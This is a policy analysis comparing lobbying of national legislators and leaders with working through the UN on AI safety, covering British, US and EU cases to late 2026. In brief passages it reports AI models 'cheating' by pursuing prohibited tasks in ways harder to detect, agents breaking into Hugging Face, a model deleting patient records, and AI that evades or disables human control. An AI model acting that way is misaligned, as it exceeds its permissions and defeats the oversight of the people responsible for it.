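*Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (Kalla and Broockman 2016) describes an experiment on access to legislators. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group, asked 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective visitors were constituents who had given money to political campaigns, but the group mentioned the donations to only a third of the offices. Of those offices, 18.8% provided the legislator or a senior aide, compared with 5.5%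 of the offices that were told only that the visitors were constituents. For meetings with the legislator or chief of staff, the figures were 12.5% and 2.4%. The emails did not say that anyone had given money to the legislator being asked for a meeting.

The donors got meetings with more senior people, but the experiment could not show whether they got votes. Only nine legislators signed up to the bill during the study, the same share in each group. Access may also depend on what a donor wants. In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez used public-records requests to test local governments in five states and found no evidence that donors did better.

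Ordinary constituents can change legislators' votes, at least on issues that get little public attention. In Michigan in 2011, a consulting firm telephoned voters, described a bill against bullying in schools and connected those who supported it to their state legislator. Researchers had randomly assigned each legislator a target of 22, 33, 65 or no calls. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) reports that legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. More calls did not increase the effect. In New Hampshire, emails from constituents raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplaces by an estimated 20 points, according to Bergan's *Contacting your legislator?*.

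Bergan expects smaller effects on subjects that get more publicity and divide the parties. AI is becoming such a subject. More than half of American voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A few dozen calls about AI may therefore achieve less now than they would have in 2022.

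Expert briefings, which AI safety groups rely on, have a weaker record. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. In one, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well briefed members in person about bills to help veterans. Legislators formally backed 13.5% of the bills he was assigned to explain to them, compared with 16.3% in the control group. In the other three, a college's lobbyist and the head of a trade association sent written research about education funding, which also had no measurable effect.

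A member of the legislature's own staff gave some of the same briefings on veterans' bills, and support for those bills was 26.7%. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral colleague more than a lobbyist, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. The staffer happened to be assigned more of the popular bills. After the researchers adjusted for this, the gain fell from ten points to four, with a standard error of about three, so it could easily be due to chance. If they are right, UN officials may have the same advantage, because they also advise without representing a client.

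The setting may matter too. In California, a lobbying firm invited some legislators or their staff to a restaurant and asked to meet others in their offices. Those invited to a restaurant were over 25 points more likely to support the firm's policy in public, while office meetings had no such effect, according to Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*. Camp and colleagues cite a gain of 12 points from the same research, *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022). The larger figure might cover those who went to the restaurant, and the smaller one everyone invited. The invitation worked best on legislators who already leaned towards the firm's view.

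Camp and colleagues note that their lobbyists approached legislators late, when the proposals were largely settled, and that lobbyists may have more influence during drafting. None of the researchers tested lobbying of prime ministers, who have far more power than state legislators to act on what they hear.

### Britain in 2023

On 24 May 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and discussed risks ranging from disinformation to threats to human existence. Two weeks later, he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. On 26 October he announced an AI Safety Institute. Ministers and company heads attended the summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Some leading companies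 also agreed to let governments test new models before release.

The policy began before the company heads came to Downing Street. The government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April, a month before the meeting, and that taskforce became the institute. Sunak had also been reading the public warnings, and wanted Britain to be a centre of the AI industry. The meeting may have made him more ambitious or given him confidence that the companies would come to a summit.

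Sunak could act quickly because nothing he wanted needed a new law. A prime minister can invite guests, find money and create a government institute without one. Five months after the meeting, Britain had committed money and staff, which is the fourth degree on the five-step scale. Guterres convened his advisory body on the day Sunak announced the institute, but the General Assembly didn't create the scientific panel until 22 months later.

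Labour also kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election, and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that the institute's staff have studied how models "cheat", for instance by pursuing a task their instructions prohibit, and found signs that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect. But the institute cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release.

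### The British law that has not come

Labour had promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. More than two years later, Britain still had no comprehensive AI law, and Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, had not introduced a bill, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to stop companies from building superintelligence, has been lobbying British politicians since December 2024. It began with no contacts in Parliament. About three staff members wrote to politicians, briefed those who replied and asked them to sign a short statement in favour of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". By 5 May 2026, after more than 160 meetings, 125 politicians had signed, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (lgonza, 2026). Of these, 93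 sat at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

Members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the analysis, and ControlAI commented on a draft. They disclose both facts. They call the campaign one of the fastest of its kind in recent British politics. About half the politicians who had not already backed it signed after a meeting. That rate is impressive, but people who accept a meeting about human extinction are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so we can't infer from it how many politicians the briefings persuaded.

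Besides collecting signatures, ControlAI helped Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, draft an amendment in March 2026 that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat in the House of Lords, proposed a similar power. The government rejected the idea of a kill switch.

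On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban the development and use of superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it can evade or disable the human authorities meant to control it. It would also require ministers to monitor and restrict "precursors", the inputs that could help someone build such a system.

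Three days later, more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, asked Burnham to support the bill. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government replied that this was not the right approach. The second reading was set for 13 November, but Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, which an individual legislator introduces without the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that such bills very rarely become law because they get so little parliamentary time.

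ControlAI clearly influenced Sobel's bill, and few UN officials can show such clear influence on a text. But the legislators ControlAI persuaded could not grant its main request, and the British government's position has barely changed. About 46 of the 125 signatories sit in the House of Commons, where they make up 7% of members, and most ministers have not signed. The statement asked for regulation, so some signatories may not want a ban.

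An older campaign shows what it might take to achieve more through lobbying. In 2005 Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, began asking for a law to cut Britain's carbon emissions. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The government announced a bill after 18 months, and it became law in 2008. Friends of the Earth had at least 120 staff, by lgonza's estimate, and most MPs already accepted that climate change was real.

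### Washington in September 2026

American politicians acted faster in the autumn of 2026, though it is hard to say who influenced them. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies to coordinate the pace of development, and governments to cooperate across borders. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators. Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, thought this far too little. He argued that slowing down would do nothing to remove the danger of extinction and that only a worldwide ban would work (Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*).

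On 23 and 24 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills close to what Miotti wanted. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, both would create a federal department for AI. Under Casar's bill, companies could not train or modify models above a size limit until the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. The limit would start at 10²⁵ computing operations, which companies had passed by 2023. People who recklessly broke parts of the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills went to committees.

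The White House chose milder measures. On 25 September, after Donald Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, with another exchange due by November. This is a promise to share information, and it will reach the fourth degree on the scale once one side tells the other something useful. The arrangement does not include UN officials or the other 191 member states.

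On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised stronger internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Associated Press described this as self-policing. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, but a president has other ways to press companies that need export licences and government contracts. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December the White House had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire their auditors. If the companies do so, outsiders will be able to judge the accord by whom they hire and what those auditors may publish.

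Amodei's essay came before the bills, the channel and the accord, but that doesn't mean it caused them. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. An Anthropic engineer, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a public warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. ControlAI had been sharing a draft ban with congressional offices of both parties for months, and Amodei and Altman also spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. The president was preparing for a November election and had his own reasons to be seen acting. To separate these influences, a researcher would need to know when officials began drafting the accord and the agreement with China, and whom they consulted.

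Congress has since become more ambitious. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious proposals on frontier AI. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with tests for advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Trump signed an order this year that rules out mandatory licensing, although Hashim and colleagues say his administration's approach already comes close to it.

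The Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, they would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. For the next two years, a campaigner who wants a federal law has to persuade either the president or enough Republicans to override him.

### Companies lobby too

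In principle, anyone can lobby national leaders directly, but AI companies do it far more than safety groups. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings on AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from October 2024 to December 2025, while ControlAI had about one. At the department responsible for technology, ministers heard from industry almost nine times as often as from everyone else combined.

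The real contrast is a little smaller than in these numbers, because ControlAI chose to concentrate on backbenchers, whose meetings are not published. Ministers also have good reasons to talk to companies they may regulate. Still, a minister who hears about AI from industry five times a week will know the industry's objections to a safety law very well.

In the United States, companies and other groups spend more than $3 billion a year lobbying Congress on all subjects. They also fund election campaigns. Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. If Kalla and Broockman's results hold for AI, such money will at least affect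 who gets to speak to the legislator and who speaks to a junior aide.

A new president can also undo what lobbying has achieved. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest AI models to give the government the results of their safety tests. This duty was binding, but it depended on a presidential order, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

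Working through the UN did not keep American policy from changing after the same election. The General Assembly resolution on safe AI that Biden's diplomats led in March 2024 is still in force, but the Trump administration pursues a different policy. A statute would have been harder to undo, because Congress would have had to vote to repeal it.

### One request by both routes

Incident reporting is a good case for comparing the routes because campaigners, companies and UN officials have all asked for it. The full request is that companies be required to tell a government when something goes seriously wrong, and that governments then be required to tell one another.

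| Date | Route | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | UN | The Secretary-General's advisory body lists incident reporting among the tasks of international AI governance |
| June 2024 | Direct | The EU adopts its AI Act, which makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models report serious incidents |
| 2 August 2025 | Direct | That duty begins to apply |
| 29 September 2025 | Direct | California's governor signs a law that makes large developers report critical safety incidents to the state from January 2026 |
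| 23 September 2026 | UN | The heads of Anthropic and Hugging Face ask the Security Council for better incident reporting |
| 25 September 2026 | Direct | The United States announces its incident channel with China |
| 23 November 2026 | UN | Guterres asks in Bridgetown for a risk framework within a year; his envoy wants it to include the exchange of incident reports |
| 3–4 May 2027 | UN | Governments can discuss the idea at the second Global Dialogue |

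"Direct" here means that legislators or leaders acted outside the UN. It does not mean that a lobbyist persuaded them.

Direct lobbying is well ahead of the UN route on the first part. The EU has reached the fifth degree, and California has done the same as far as a state can. Most leading American laboratories are in California, so its law covers many of the companies that matter. The UN route has produced only speeches and a proposal almost three years after the advisory body raised the subject.

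Neither route has made much progress on the second part. The EU comes closest, because developers report to an AI Office that serves 27 countries. California has no duty to warn Arvenia when a model used in Arvenia's hospitals has deleted patient records elsewhere. China and the United States may warn each other, but nobody has promised to pass those warnings on to other countries.

The UN could add most by helping governments agree on common definitions and on who receives companies' reports. Companies would produce many of these reports under EU and California law. Other countries would probably wait a long time if they needed a UN text before asking companies for anything.

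### The two routes side by side

| | Direct lobbying | UN route |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first commitment | About five months from Sunak's meeting to his announcement of the institute; over three years from the first proposal of the EU's AI Act to its adoption | 22 months from the start of the advisory body to the creation of the panel and the dialogue |
| Degree of commitment | Up to the fifth, as in the EU; Britain has stopped at the fourth | Mostly the first to third on AI so far |
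| States covered | Usually one, or 27 through the EU | Up to 193, but each decides how much to do |
| Durability | A statute usually lasts; an executive order may last only until the next president | Resolutions stay in force, but governments can ignore them, and the dialogue needs renewal after 2027 |
| Cost | About three staff for ControlAI's work in Parliament; far more for a national campaign with mass support | Months of work for diplomats and UN staff, plus travel that poorer countries struggle to pay for |
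| Who gets access | Voters, donors, companies and well-connected experts; foreigners much less often | All governments, UN officials and, at some meetings, companies and civil society |

The British case in the first row makes direct lobbying look more effective than it is, because Sunak was already interested, needed no law and had money to spend. A fair comparison would include all the leaders whom campaigners approached without success, but nobody keeps a list of them. The EU's AI Act is a better guide to how long binding rules take, though even there most governments wanted such a law.

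Access matters most to people in countries without frontier developers. A voter in Ohio can call her senator about OpenAI, and the Michigan experiment suggests that such calls sometimes work. A voter in Ghana has no US senator to call, even if an OpenAI agent breaks into her bank, but her government can raise the matter at the UN, where it has a vote and can look for allies.

Someone who wants limits on how companies train frontier models can directly lobby the people able to impose them, most of whom are in Washington and Beijing. But foreign campaigners have much less access to Chinese leaders than to American ones, and the experiments on American legislators provide almost no evidence about how officials in Beijing decide. Meetings between governments, including those at the UN, may be one of the few ways to reach Chinese leaders.

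### Using the UN to press governments at home

Campaigners can use both routes. A UN meeting has a public date, and heads of government who attend have to say something. A group in Arvenia could ask the president a month before her speech to the General Assembly whether she supports incident reporting. If she says in the speech that she does, the group can quote her when her parliament debates a bill.

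The Global Call for AI Red Lines tried this on a larger scale. Maria Ressa announced it on 22 September 2025, as leaders were arriving for the General Assembly. More than 70 organisations supported it, and more than 200 prominent people signed it at the launch, including Yoshua Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of leading AI companies. It asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", or bans on certain uses and behaviours of AI, and to ensure that these were enforced. The campaigners suggested examples such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human control, but left the final list to governments.

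With less than a month to go, governments have not concluded such an agreement. Two days after the launch, Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that he rejected centralised control of AI, though he was speaking generally, not responding to the campaigners. The Finnish and Norwegian declaration on human control of AI, which 32 countries now support, is probably the closest to a favourable response. It is not known whether the call influenced the declaration.

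The deadline may still have been useful, as a deadline was for autonomous weapons. But the call creates a difficulty for the scientific panel, which is not allowed to recommend policies. Bengio and Ressa became its co-chairs a few months after signing the call, so a government that dislikes the panel's findings on loss of control can point out that both had already called for prohibitions.

British campaigners have used international meetings in a similar way. When governments met in New Delhi in February 2026 for an AI summit outside the UN, Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, called on Britain to lead efforts towards a moratorium on superintelligence (Hunt, *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*). Darren Jones, a Labour MP, instead wrote to the prime minister and the OECD to urge the UN to step in, Mondaq reports.

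The 70 legislators who wrote to Burnham in September also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on superintelligence. Twelve days later, the foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of that presidency. He may have planned to say so before the letter arrived, and he did not promise a treaty. But the legislators can now raise his public commitment in Parliament, and check by the Manchester summit in December 2027 whether Britain has proposed the agreement they asked for.
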